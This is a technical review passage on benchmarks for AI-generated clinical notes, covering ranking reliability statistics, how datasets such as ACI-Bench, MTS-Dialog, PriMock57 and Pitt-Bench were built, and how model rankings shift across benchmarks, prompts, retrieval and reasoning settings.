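A benchmark's reliability depends on which models are being compared. If the real gaps between the eleven models were half as large and the standard errors stayed the same, the reliability on ACI-Bench would drop from 0.33 to 0.11. In practice, buyers usually choose between models of similar quality. Carandang and colleagues found that 11 of their 12 models scored within 3.6 points of one another, on a 100-point scale, in similarity to the reference notes.

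Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how many items it takes to separate similar models. They drew small samples from large benchmarks and checked how often each sample put two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They called a comparison dependable if the orders matched at least 80% of the time. One test used 32 models of about the same size on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. With 25 questions, no sampling method could dependably order models less than 5 percentage points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to order dependably.

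Two rankings can correlate well overall even when they are unreliable for models with similar scores. In another test by Yauney and colleagues, rankings from samples of ten questions had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the full benchmark on one set of tasks and 0.43 on another, yet in both cases models had to be 6 points apart to be compared dependably. The top of a ranking is usually easier to establish than the middle, because the best model tends to be well ahead of most of the others. The tests used questions marked either right or wrong, so the numbers do not transfer directly to graded notes, where a single item can carry more information.

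Saturation, when most models score close to the maximum, narrows the gaps between their scores in the same way. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports results near the ceiling of MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, with its responses split into halves. Over six splits, the second half kept 24 of the 32 orderings of models found in the first half and reversed eight. That corresponds to a tau of 0.5 between halves that share the same task, source and scoring rule, so a separate benchmark could hardly be expected to agree with MathArena more closely.

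The choice of models can also push a correlation up. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) matches each benchmark with the ones it correlates with most, accepting pairs with as few as five models in common. Some of the high correlations are between benchmarks from different categories, which the paper attributes to the mix of models, since the strongest model overall tends to lead on both. Picking the best match from a long list also favors correlations that are high by chance. With five models, even a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from −0.28 to 0.99.

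Adding very weak models to a study of note benchmarks would raise both the benchmarks' reliability and the correlation between them, without making either figure more informative about the models a clinic is considering. The models in the study should span the same range of quality as those the clinic is considering, and the study should include enough notes to detect the differences among them.

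### Expected agreement between two benchmarks of the same kind

*STRABLE* (2026) derives how closely two independent benchmarks should agree if they differ only by chance. STRABLE is a collection of 108 tables for comparing methods that predict one column from the others. The derivation assumes that a benchmark consists of N datasets drawn at random from a large population, and that a model's score on each dataset is its true average over the population plus normally distributed noise with variance σ².

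Take two models whose true averages differ by Δ. Averaged over N datasets, the observed gap between them has mean Δ and variance 2σ²/N. The probability that the benchmark puts the better model ahead is therefore

p = Φ(Δ√N / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Now draw a second benchmark of the same size. Both benchmarks order the pair correctly with probability p², and both get it wrong with probability (1 − p)². They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Kendall's tau counts agreements minus disagreements, so the pair contributes p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)². The expected tau is the average over all pairs of models:

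expected tau = average of (2p − 1)²

The expected tau between one benchmark and the true ranking is the average of 2p − 1, which is higher than the expected tau between two benchmarks. If p is 0.9 for every pair, a benchmark has an expected tau of 0.8 with the true ranking but only 0.64 with a second benchmark. Disagreement between two benchmarks therefore overstates the error in either one, because it includes the errors of both.

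As N grows, the expected disagreement, 1 − tau, eventually shrinks in proportion to

exp(−Δ_min² × N / (4σ²)) / √N,

where Δ_min is the smallest true gap between any two models. The most closely matched pair sets the pace. Finding the best model usually takes fewer datasets, because what matters then is the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, and this can be much larger than the smallest gap in the whole list.

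A more realistic version of the derivation allows different models to do well on different kinds of data. The speed then depends on the gap between two models' average performance, divided by how much the difference between them varies from dataset to dataset. Two models with very different strengths can be hard to rank even if one is clearly better on average.

To check the theory, the study compared rankings from separate halves of STRABLE. With 54 tables in each half, the expected tau was about 0.86, meaning that 7% of pairs changed order. Extrapolating to two benchmarks of 108 tables gives a tau of about 0.90. The estimated tau between the full benchmark's ranking and the true ranking is 0.93.

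The same reasoning applies to notes, with conversations in place of datasets. Suppose that two models' true Prometheus scores differ by 0.05 and that each score has a standard error of 0.06, as is typical for ACI-Bench in the study. The benchmark would rank the two models correctly 72% of the time, and the pair would contribute only 0.20 to the expected tau between two such benchmarks. With six times as many notes, the ranking would be correct 93% of the time and the contribution would rise to 0.72.

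All of this assumes that both benchmarks draw on the same population. Rankings can disagree much more when they don't, as STRABLE found when it ranked methods separately on the third of its tables with the most words per cell and the third with the fewest. Tau between the two rankings was about 0.09, whereas two random sets of that size would have had an expected tau of more than 0.8. More tables of either kind would have made each ranking more precise, but would not have made the two rankings agree. ACI-Bench conversations are about nine times as long as those in MTS-Dialog, so the two note benchmarks are also unlikely to be random draws from one population.

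## Who made the note benchmarks, and how

Clinics rarely record visits, and privacy rules make the few recordings hard to publish, so most people who build note benchmarks use substitutes. Some hire actors to play the patients, some ask annotators to invent a conversation that fits an existing note, and some have a language model write both sides. A few teams have recently recorded real visits. The method affects how much of the conversation belongs in the note and how much of the note comes from the conversation, and therefore which skills a model needs to score well.

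### Acted and scripted visits

The 207 visits in ACI-Bench began as marketing demonstrations. In 112 of them, a doctor and a lay volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms. Only these visits were role-played, although Yim and colleagues apply that label to the whole set. A team of at least five medical experts created the other 95 from their own experience and from studying real visits. In 55 of those, the doctor gives commands to a virtual assistant, such as "Hey Dragon show me the diabetes labs". In the remaining 40, the doctor addresses a scribe before or after the visit, for example to dictate the examination findings.

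These styles probably require different skills. A model can copy dictated findings into the note almost word for word, but it has to leave out commands, and it has to do the most rewriting for natural conversation. Comparing models' scores on each style would show whether these differences affect performance.

An automatic system drafted the notes in ACI-Bench, and scribes or physicians then checked and rewrote them. Later descriptions of the dataset obscure this. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reuses 100 of the visits in a wider benchmark whose reference texts it describes as expert-written. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, traces ACI-Bench to "various sources", including transcribed medical conversations. The drafts matter because an editor may correct their errors without reconsidering which facts they include. If much of the drafted text survived,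 ACI-Bench would favor models that select and phrase facts as the drafting system did. This is an inference from the procedure, and checking it would require the original drafts.

The demonstration notes also contained details from imaginary medical records, such as blood pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked the text that the conversation did not support, and software deleted it. They deliberately left some unsupported details, including patients' names and ages. Afterwards, 95% of note sentences in a sample of 20 ACI-Bench visits could be linked to the transcript, compared with 84% in Yim and colleagues' set of 163 real family-medicine visits. The deletions are fair to a model that has only the transcript, since it could match an unmentioned blood pressure reading only by guessing. But they also make the transcript look like a more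 complete source for the note than it is in practice.

For *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) recorded 57 mock consultations at Babylon, a British telemedicine company. Seven clinicians saw 57 actors, each of whom had studied a card describing a patient's symptoms, history and medicines. The clinicians kept to roughly their usual ten minutes and wrote the notes themselves. The reference notes therefore reflect what the clinician in the consultation thought worth writing down, so a model should score better if it is selective and brief.

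### Conversations written from notes

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues made MTS-Dialog from existing clinical notes, as they describe in *An Empirical Study of Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Encounters* (2023). They gave eight annotators with medical backgrounds anonymized notes from a public collection called MTSamples, and the annotators invented a conversation for one section of a note at a time. The annotators produced 1,701 conversations in about 1,800 hours, and 1,035 of these are in general medicine.

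Under the guidelines, annotators had to turn technical terms into everyday speech. For example, "open reduction internal fixation" could become "We will have to do surgery on it". Annotators could invent plausible details, and they had to make each conversation more detailed than its note, except for the names of problems, tests and treatments. They also had to include false starts, interruptions and slang.

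The MTS-Dialog conversations are still tidier than real ones. Ben Abacha and colleagues mixed 52 of them with 52 real excerpts of matched length and asked an experienced medical scribe to tell them apart. The scribe recognized 47 of the 52 invented conversations but also labeled 22 of the real ones as invented. The real excerpts averaged 1.77 disfluencies, such as false starts and filler words, compared with 0.63 in the invented conversations, and had nearly twice as many interruptions. A model that performs poorly on messy speech would do better on MTS-Dialog, although the experiment did not test any models.

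Language models have made this method much cheaper. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write the conversations in *NoteChat* from a collection of 167,000 published case reports. Their software extracts the medical terms from each report into a checklist. One copy of the model then writes the doctor's lines and another writes the patient's, until the conversation covers the checklist. A final step makes the conversation sound more natural. Case reports tend to describe unusual patients and do not follow the layout of a clinic note, so NoteChat mainly tests whether a model can reconstruct a medical summary.

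In *MedSynth* (Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the notes as well. The researchers chose about 2,000 of the most common diagnosis codes in American insurance claims and generated five notes for each. GPT-4o then wrote a conversation to match each note. In a last pass, it added small talk and checked that the conversation contained everything in the note.

Two other synthetic sets are less well documented. Omi Health's *Omi-Sum 3B* (2024) announces a model trained on 10,000 synthetic conversations with SOAP notes, but doesn't explain how the company produced them. *MEDIC* (2024), a framework for evaluating medical models, uses a "SOAP Note" set of 250 synthetic conversations, which it credits to a 2023 paper by Wang and others. They may be the NoteChat team, but the shared surname is weak evidence.

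### Recordings of real visits

Pitt-Bench consists of 45 rehabilitation sessions that Hossain, Zhao and colleagues recorded with adult inpatients at a single site (*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, 2026). Nineteen sessions were occupational therapy, 19 were physical therapy and seven were speech-language therapy. The references are the notes the therapists wrote as part of their ordinary work. The data contain protected health information, so other researchers cannot download them.

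Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues released ThaiClinicBench with their paper *ASCRIBE* (2026). It contains 44 real visits to a clinic in Thailand. The patients consented, the researchers removed identifying details by hand, and physicians wrote the notes. The team also holds a private collection of 400 Thai outpatient visits. Its conversations average 328 words, compared with 703 in ThaiClinicBench, so real outpatient visits can differ greatly in length even within one country.

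The table lists these datasets and the real visits from Yim and colleagues' comparison. Lengths are averages in words or tokens. Yim and colleagues' token counts for MTS-Dialog and PriMock57 equal the word counts in the datasets' own papers, so the two units are probably close. The last column is the conversation's length divided by the note's.

| Dataset | Setting | Conversation | Note | Written first | Pairs | Length (conversation / note) | Ratio |
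|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | Mostly primary care | Doctor and volunteer, or medical experts | Automatic draft rewritten by experts | Conversation | 207 | 1,302 / 490 | 2.7 |
| PriMock57 | UK telemedicine | Clinicians and actors | The same clinicians | Conversation | 57 | 1,489 / 161 | 9.2 |
| MTS-Dialog | Clinic or emergency visits | Eight annotators | Sections of existing notes | Note | 1,701 | 142 / 48 | 3.0 |
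| NoteChat | Published case reports | GPT-3.5 | Case-report summaries | Note | 167,000 | 561 / 301 | 1.9 |
| MedSynth | About 2,000 common diagnoses | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Note | 10,035 | 1,070 / 621 | 1.7 |
| OMI | – | Synthetic | Synthetic | – | 10,000 | – | – |
| SOAP Note | – | Synthetic | – | – | 250 | – | – |
| Pitt-Bench | Inpatient rehabilitation | Real therapists and patients | Treating therapist | Conversation | 45 | 2,189 / 163 | 13.4 |
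| ThaiClinicBench | Thai clinic | Real doctors and patients | Physicians | Conversation | 44 | 703 / – | – |
| Yim and colleagues' comparison set | US family medicine | Real doctors and patients | Existing clinical notes | Conversation | 163 | 1,505 / 683 | 2.2 |

The NoteChat lengths come from Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues, who count 207,000 pairs in that dataset, not 167,000.

### Deciding what to leave out

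When someone writes a conversation from a note, nearly every medical fact in the conversation also belongs in the note. One MTS-Dialog conversation concerns an 83-year-old woman with polycythemia vera, a blood cancer. The note records her age, her diagnosis, that she has not needed blood drawn for several months, and that she came alone. The conversation adds little except birthday wishes and a remark about independence. A model could produce a good note by repeating every medical fact in the conversation.

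In a real visit, patients mention old injuries, relatives' illnesses and symptoms that turn out not to matter, and the doctor has to decide which to record. In Yim and colleagues' comparison, the real notes drew on about a third of the transcript sentences and ACI-Bench notes on about half, so doctors in the real visits had to leave more out. The share is probably higher for a note-first dataset, which could be tested by linking the notes in MTS-Dialog to their transcript sentences in the same way.

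Wang, Yao and colleagues interviewed four physicians and a medical student, who thought that model-written conversations covered too much of the note. Laboratory results, for example, often go into a real note without anyone reading them aloud. In one conversation written by GPT-4, the patient recited the exact strengths of three medicines, including two combination tablets.

A conversation can be written from a note without copying much of its wording. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared conversations that GPT-4 and NoteChat generated from the same notes. GPT-4's conversations scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with the notes, while NoteChat's scored 37, close to the 35 for conversations that people produced. A benchmark using GPT-4's conversations would presumably reward copying more than one using NoteChat's.

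Real notes also contain facts that nobody said. Therapists see how a patient walks or how much help a transfer from bed to chair takes, and they write it down without describing it aloud. Hossain and colleagues split the Pitt-Bench notes into 862 claims and had five language models judge whether the transcript supported each one. A majority of the models judged 475 claims (55%) unsupported. The exact share is uncertain because all five models agreed on only 381 claims, but the unsupported share of those was similar, at 59%.

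A model cannot recover such facts from a transcript. If all models miss them equally, every score drops but the ranking stays the same. A model that guesses routine findings, such as a normal gait, could gain marks when the guess matches the therapist's note. MedSynth largely removes the reason to guess by putting everything in the conversation, so it cannot test how a model behaves when the conversation is incomplete.

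### Compression ratios

Hossain and colleagues report 13 words of speech per word of note in Pitt-Bench, which uses real visits, and 2.5 in the 40 acted ACI-Bench visits they used. Real visits do not always have higher ratios than acted ones, however. Real family-medicine visits have a ratio of 2.2, slightly below ACI-Bench, while the mock consultations in PriMock57 have a ratio of 9.2. The ratio seems to depend more on the note-writing habits of a specialty or an employer than on whether the patient is an actor.

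The ratio also does not measure how much a writer left out, because notes can include material from outside the conversation. Partly for this reason, the real family-medicine notes were longer than ACI-Bench notes even though they used a smaller share of the conversation. In Pitt-Bench, only about 45% of the claims in the notes came from the conversation. If these claims take up 45% of the notes' words, the therapists condensed about 2,190 spoken words into about 73, a ratio of 30 to 1.

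Still, the length of the reference directly affects ROUGE-1, which falls when either note contains words that the other lacks. Suppose a model writes 490 words, the average for an ACI-Bench note, and the reference has 161, the average for PriMock57. Even if the model's note contains every word of the reference, its score cannot exceed

2 × 161 / (490 + 161) = 0.49.

The same limit applies to a model that writes 161 words when the ACI-Bench reference has 490. The arithmetic therefore shows that if one model tends to write long notes and another short ones, this difference alone could reverse their order between the two benchmarks. How often that happens depends on how strongly models keep to one length when the prompt does not specify any.

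Other metrics can penalize length too. Hossain and colleagues had models check their draft notes against the transcript and add missing facts. The transcript supported three-quarters of the added claims. The revised notes recovered more of what the therapists had written, but their average claim-level F1, which balances completeness against extra material, fell from 26.8 to 25.4. The models' notes averaged 37 claims, compared with 19 in the therapists' notes. The additions lowered the score because the therapists had chosen to leave most of that information out of their notes, which served as the references.

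### One section or a whole note

Most MTS-Dialog items are shorter than average because a few very long ones, including a reference text of 1,182 words, pull the averages up. The median conversation has 88 words and the median reference text has 18, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. A quarter of the reference texts have six words or fewer, which is about enough to record that a patient has no known allergies.

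An item of this kind tests whether a model can recognize a fact and put it into clinical language. In ACI-Bench, the model has to move a late remark about family history to the top of the note and keep the plan consistent with a medicine list written several paragraphs earlier. These shorter items don't require either, because the conversation usually covers only one subject.

Yim and colleagues provide some direct evidence that writing a whole note is a separate skill. They trained one version of BART to write the whole ACI-Bench note at once and another to write its four parts separately. The first scored 41.8 on single-word overlap and the second scored 51.6. On the assessment and plan, the first scored zero and the second scored 43.3. Part of the reason is that BART can handle only 1,024 tokens, and the assessment and plan come last. The grading software also relied on headings to find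 each part. Testing BART only on single sections would have missed this serious failure, though the gap may be far smaller for current models, which can read and write much longer texts.

A benchmark's notes can cover every section and still have unrealistic proportions. In Yim and colleagues' comparison, the assessment and plan averaged 192 tokens in ACI-Bench notes and 122 in real notes, which were longer overall. It made up 39% of an ACI-Bench note but only 18% of a real one. A model that documents treatment plans well but histories poorly would probably do better on ACI-Bench than in the clinics that supplied the real visits.

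### Conventions in the reference notes

Reference notes also reflect writing habits that have little to do with accuracy. One note in PriMock57 reports that the patient "looks well, not in pain" and ends with "Pt happy with and understands plan". The annotators who cleaned ACI-Bench deleted very similar phrases as unsupported, such as statements that the patient was in no apparent distress or agreed with the plan. A model that routinely adds such lines would match the reference in PriMock57 but lose marks for unsupported text in ACI-Bench.

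Note-writing conventions can change even within one company. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) describes an earlier set of 57 mock consultations at Babylon, for which doctors had to write notes that patients could read, in the language of the consultation and without abbreviations. In PriMock57, Babylon's clinicians wrote "Hx" for history and "Pmhx" for past medical history. Both sets contain short primary-care consultations between British doctors and simulated patients, but a model that writes plain English would match only the earlier set's notes.

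Headings vary within ACI-Bench itself, so the number of usable notes can depend on how researchers treat them. Because of this variation, *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) used only the 126 notes with a section called "assessment and plan". Yim and colleagues grouped related headings and found this part in all 207 notes.

Some researchers write prompts to suit these conventions. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) includes a prompt for ACI-Bench that asks for a "long, exhaustive clinical note" in five sections and tells the model to expand on every symptom. Those instructions would hurt a model's scores on PriMock57 or Pitt-Bench, where the reference notes average about 160 words.

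The clearest disagreement about what a good note looks like is between ACI-Bench and *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), which kept ACI-Bench's conversations but replaced its notes. Wang, Gao and colleagues wanted to train a small model to write outpatient notes, but found that the ACI-Bench references varied too much in format, style and quality to serve as a standard, especially in the assessment and plan. A panel of internal medicine physicians agreed on a simple "best practice" format, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote new references in it.

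The new references covered only the subjective part and the assessment and plan. The team's physicians considered it impractical for a doctor to speak all the examination findings aloud, and pointed out that laboratory and imaging results usually enter the record automatically. By contrast, 201 of the 207 original ACI-Bench notes have an examination section. The two sets of references therefore differ in what content they expect from a model, as well as in how they expect it to be written.

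Wang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their format reflects the views of one group of internists in one organization and might not suit, for example, orthopedic surgeons. The physicians chose the format, but Gemini selected and phrased the facts, so word overlap with the new references partly measures similarity to Gemini's output. The study shows that competent physicians can reject a benchmark's notes as a standard, but it does not show that replacing those notes changes the ranking of models. Scoring the same generated notes against both sets of references would be an easy way to test this.

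Physicians' notes are also an imperfect standard. In a blinded comparison on 40 ACI-Bench conversations, three doctors rated notes by physicians, by Gemini and by the team's own model. Gemini's notes scored highest on average for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. One reviewer marked down 39 of the physicians' notes for accuracy or completeness, compared with 22 of Gemini's. A metric that treats a physician's note as the perfect answer would penalize a model for including something the physician forgot.

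Other teams also replaced notes to get a consistent style. Kalavantavanich and colleagues had physicians' notes for their private set of Thai visits, but trained their model on notes that Gemini wrote and GPT-5.4 revised. *Speech-to-SOAP* (2026) combines ACI-Bench, MTS-Dialog, PriMock57, OMI and another synthetic set for training. Where a dataset lacked notes in SOAP form, a language model wrote new ones to even out differences in style and terminology.

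### Datasets that share material

Several of these datasets share material, so similar results on them are weaker evidence that they measure the same ability. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with sample notes from ACI-Bench to write MedSynth's notes, and with sample conversations to write its conversations. A model may therefore do well on both datasets just because it has learned ACI-Bench's headings and phrasing.

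Ruan and colleagues' benchmark has even more in common with ACI-Bench, since it uses 100 of the same visits. It scores notes with a 29-item checklist, and GPT-4o fills in the expected answers from the original reference notes. If the reference omits something, that item reads "N/A". The benchmark therefore changes the scoring but keeps the same conversations and the original judgment about which facts to record. Close agreement between the two benchmarks would mostly show that the new scoring rule preserves the ranking.

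Benchmark names can also be misleading. Wang, Yao and colleagues report tests on "MTS-Dialog", but they describe using a long version with 87 complete visits, which they credit to Yim and colleagues. ACI-Bench has 87 visits in its training and validation sets (67 and 20), with the same average number of turns. Some of their MTS-Dialog results are therefore almost certainly ACI-Bench results, and comparing those with another team's ACI-Bench scores would not be a comparison of two different benchmarks.

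## The same systems run on several note benchmarks

Besides Arias-Duart and colleagues, a 2023 contest and four studies published in 2026 ran at least some of the same systems on two or more note benchmarks. A "system" here is the model together with its prompt, any sample notes in the prompt and any extra training. In the 2026 studies, models given the same prompt and settings ranked in mostly the same order from one benchmark to the next. Prompts and sample notes had less consistent effects, and some raised scores on one benchmark but lowered them on another.

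### The MEDIQA-Chat contest

*Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which 17 teams summarized medical conversations. In Task A, teams wrote one section of a note for each of 200 short conversations from MTS-Dialog. In Task B, teams wrote whole notes for 40 visits from ACI-Bench. Each team could submit up to three runs per task.

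The organizers scored Task A with the average of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. For Task B, they scored the whole note with ROUGE-1 alone, because BERTScore and BLEURT can process only 512 tokens at a time, and also scored each section separately with the three-metric average. Seven teams have scores on both tasks, and the table shows each team's best run, with its rank among the seven in brackets.

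| Team | Task A (MTS-Dialog) | Task B (ACI-Bench), whole note | Task B (ACI-Bench), by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| WangLab | 0.579 (1) | 0.614 (1) | 0.648 (1) |
| SummQA | 0.574 (2) | 0.494 (5) | 0.554 (2) |
| Cadence | 0.562 (3) | 0.530 (3) | 0.433 (5) |
| GersteinLab | 0.550 (4) | 0.501 (4) | 0.527 (3) |
| Calvados | 0.522 (5) | 0.431 (6) | 0.371 (6) |
| HuskyScribe | 0.518 (6) | 0.310 (7) | 0.285 (7) |
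| HealthMavericks | 0.468 (7) | 0.531 (2) | 0.515 (4) |

WangLab won both Task A (MTS-Dialog) and Task B (ACI-Bench). Across the seven teams, Task A scores have a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.71 with the Task B section scores, but only 0.36 with the whole-note scores. The two sets of Task B scores cover the same teams and the same 40 visits, and their rank correlation with each other is 0.68. Changing the scoring rule on ACI-Bench therefore reordered the teams about as much as moving from MTS-Dialog to the ACI-Bench section scores did.

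One team, HealthMavericks, accounts for much of the disagreement. It ranked last on Task A but second or fourth on Task B, and without it the correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.83. The team entered both fine-tuned models and GPT-3, and the organizers could not get its code to run, so it is hard to tell why its ranks differed. With seven teams, the correlations are also very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from −0.08 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.71 and from −0.54 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.36.

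A more basic problem is that the contest compared teams, and several teams changed systems between tasks. WangLab won Task A with Flan-T5, a small model fine-tuned on the contest's training data. For Task B it also used GPT-4, with similar visits and their notes in the prompt. WangLab's consistent first place may therefore reflect the team's skill more than any model's ability.

Three teams each used the same kind of model for both tasks. SummQA prompted GPT-4, with seven sample conversations for Task A and one for Task B. Cadence fine-tuned BART, and Calvados fine-tuned LongT5. On the three-metric average, SummQA ranked first of the three, Cadence second and Calvados third on both tasks. On ROUGE-1 alone, Cadence ranked ahead of SummQA on both tasks. The order of these three teams therefore changed with the metric but not with the benchmark.

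*SummQA at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* suggests why word overlap counted against SummQA. Mathur, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 wrote shorter summaries than their fine-tuned models and followed the wording of the conversation less closely. Both differences would reduce the number of words shared with a long reference note, without necessarily making the note worse. In *GersteinLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023*, Tang, Tran and colleagues (2023) tried both fine-tuning and GPT-4 with sample notes, and their expert annotators preferred the GPT-4 notes to those of all the other baselines.

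The organizers also ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 on both tasks, with a short prompt and no sample notes. GPT-4 outscored ChatGPT on all three scores, though by only 0.003 to 0.043. Of the seven teams, GPT-4 beat only HealthMavericks on Task A, but on Task B it beat four on whole notes and three by section. Without sample notes, GPT-4 was therefore much more competitive on ACI-Bench (Task B) than on MTS-Dialog (Task A). One possible reason is that a correct answer in different words loses more points when the reference is very short, which gives a larger advantage to systems that have seen the dataset's style.

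### MEDIC's two note datasets

*MEDIC* comes closer to a controlled comparison. The version published in June 2026 runs 14 open models on ACI-Bench and the synthetic SOAP Note set, with no extra training for either dataset. A language model scores the notes by checking them against the conversation, without a reference note, so the reference writers' habits cannot favor one system over another.

The prompts differ. The ACI-Bench prompt lists six headings, with a few words on what belongs under each. The SOAP Note prompt is longer and calls for medical jargon and abbreviations. It also instructs the model to give differential diagnoses, possible complications and the patient's outlook, and to rely solely on the transcript. Doctors often leave these things unsaid, in which case the model can't follow both instructions.

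In one worked example, Med42-v2-70B wrote a note about a woman with a rare metabolic disorder and recommended genetic counseling. The judge could not find this recommendation in the conversation, so the note lost marks for consistency. A model that ignored the prompt's request for extra content would have avoided the penalty. If the 14 models ranked differently on the two datasets, the cause could be the prompt rather than the conversations.

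The paper includes a heatmap of the rank correlations between all its tasks, but its discussion focuses on contrasts between different abilities, such as recalling medical facts and doing clinical calculations. It does not address whether the two note datasets agree. Any estimate from fourteen models would be fairly uncertain anyway, since a correlation of 0.8 would have a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.93. Six of the models also derive from Meta's Llama, which reduces the effective sample size.

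### Reasoning and retrieval on three datasets

*When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B on 250 synthetic conversations from OMI Health, 66 role-played visits from ACI-Bench and 10 mock consultations from PriMock57. It reports results separately for each dataset, so readers can see where the ranking of the systems changes. The prompts were the same for all three datasets and asked for a concise note in four sections, forbidding anything not in the conversation.

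Faisal tested three models with reasoning on or off and retrieval on or off, making 12 systems. With reasoning on, the model works through the problem at length before it writes the note. Retrieval finds the most similar training conversation from the same dataset and adds it to the prompt, together with its note, as a guide to style.

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, graded every note from 1 to 5. The table lists GPT-5.4 mini's average scores, with the best model first.

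| Setting | OMI Health | ACI-Bench | PriMock57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | GPT 4.08, Gemma 3.88, DeepSeek 3.87 | GPT 4.12, DeepSeek 4.11, Gemma 3.97 | GPT 4.10, DeepSeek and Gemma 4.00 |
| Retrieval only | GPT 4.13, DeepSeek 4.00, Gemma 3.99 | GPT 4.12, DeepSeek 3.95, Gemma 3.92 | GPT 4.00, DeepSeek 3.90, Gemma 3.86 |
| Reasoning only | Gemma 3.90, DeepSeek 3.89, GPT 3.77 | DeepSeek 4.02, Gemma 3.98, GPT 3.56 | DeepSeek 4.00, Gemma 3.90, GPT 2.50 |
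| Both | GPT 4.08, DeepSeek 4.00, Gemma 3.98 | DeepSeek 3.97, Gemma 3.94, GPT 3.41 | DeepSeek 3.90, Gemma 3.86, GPT 3.30 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first on every dataset without reasoning and last on every dataset with reasoning alone. When both features are on, its rank depends on the dataset. It is the best of the three models on OMI Health but the worst on ACI-Bench and PriMock57. The other judge, Gemma-4-E4B, produces the same rankings in that setting. Someone who tested the models only on OMI Health would pick GPT-5.4, which would be the wrong choice for the other two datasets by a wide margin.

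The same pattern appears when all 12 systems are ranked together.

| Pair of datasets | Rho, GPT-5.4 mini as judge | Rho, Gemma-4-E4B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench and PriMock57 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| ACI-Bench and OMI Health | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| PriMock57 and OMI Health | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Results on ACI-Bench and PriMock57, in which people acted out visits, agree quite closely, even though PriMock57's reference notes are a third as long. Neither set of results agrees much with those on OMI Health, which is synthetic. GPT-5.4's poor results with reasoning do not fully explain this difference. Without the two GPT-5.4 systems that use reasoning, rho between ACI-Bench and OMI Health is still only 0.14 under either judge, while rho between ACI-Bench and PriMock57 is 0.88 under GPT-5.4 mini and 0.60 under Gemma-4-E4B.

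Retrieval explains most of the remaining disagreement. There are 12 comparisons of a system with and without a retrieved example, six for each judge. On OMI Health, the score rose with the example in all 12, by 0.05 to 0.54 points. On ACI-Bench, it fell in 10, by at most about 0.2 points, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because both judges graded the same notes, but the difference in direction between the benchmarks is still unlikely to be due to chance.

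Dataset size is a likely reason. OMI Health has more than 9,000 training conversations to search, so the software can usually find a close match. Faisal used 112 ACI-Bench visits, but 66 were in the test set, which left at most 46 to search. The closest of those may well concern a different complaint and have a different layout. Synthetic notes are probably also more uniform in style, which would make any one of them a better guide to the rest. Limiting the OMI Health search to 46 conversations would show how much of the benefit comes from the larger pool.

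Faisal's main finding is about the effect of reasoning, which for GPT-5.4 has the same direction on every benchmark. The study also scored the notes from 0 to 1 by averaging seven automatic metrics. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on changed that average as follows.

| Model | OMI Health | ACI-Bench | PriMock57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.033 | −0.063 | −0.088 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.011 | −0.018 | +0.014 |
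| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.002 | −0.005 | −0.008 |

Both judges also gave GPT-5.4 lower scores with reasoning than without it on all three datasets, with and without retrieval, but the size of the drop varied by dataset. With retrieval on, the scores from the GPT-5.4 mini judge fell by 0.05 points on OMI Health and by about 0.7 on the other two datasets. A developer who used only OMI Health might reasonably have ignored the drop.

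The sign changes for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B deserve much less weight. They are small, and the one increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from only ten consultations. The judges do not clearly reproduce that increase either, since GPT-5.4 mini gave the model the same PriMock57 score with and without reasoning. These results are equally consistent with reasoning having a benchmark-specific effect and with it having no effect.

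PriMock57 is too small here to support fine distinctions. With ten notes, one point on one note moves an average by 0.1, which is GPT-5.4's lead when both features are off. For Gemma-4-E4B with retrieval, the printed averages are multiples of 1/7 rather than 1/10, so the judges probably scored only seven of its notes. The high correlation between PriMock57 and ACI-Bench is also based on 12 results from only three models in different settings.

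GPT-5.4's losses may not reflect its ability to write notes, either. With reasoning on and retrieval off, its overall automatic score has a 95% interval about four times as wide as those of the other two models. That would happen if most notes were fine but some were very bad. A limit on output length could be the cause, since reasoning uses up tokens and could leave too few for the note. Notes for longer visits might then be affected more. Faisal reports that reasoning greatly increased GPT-5.4's token use but does not discuss whether any notes were cut short. Counting the incomplete notes in each dataset would show whether this explains the losses.

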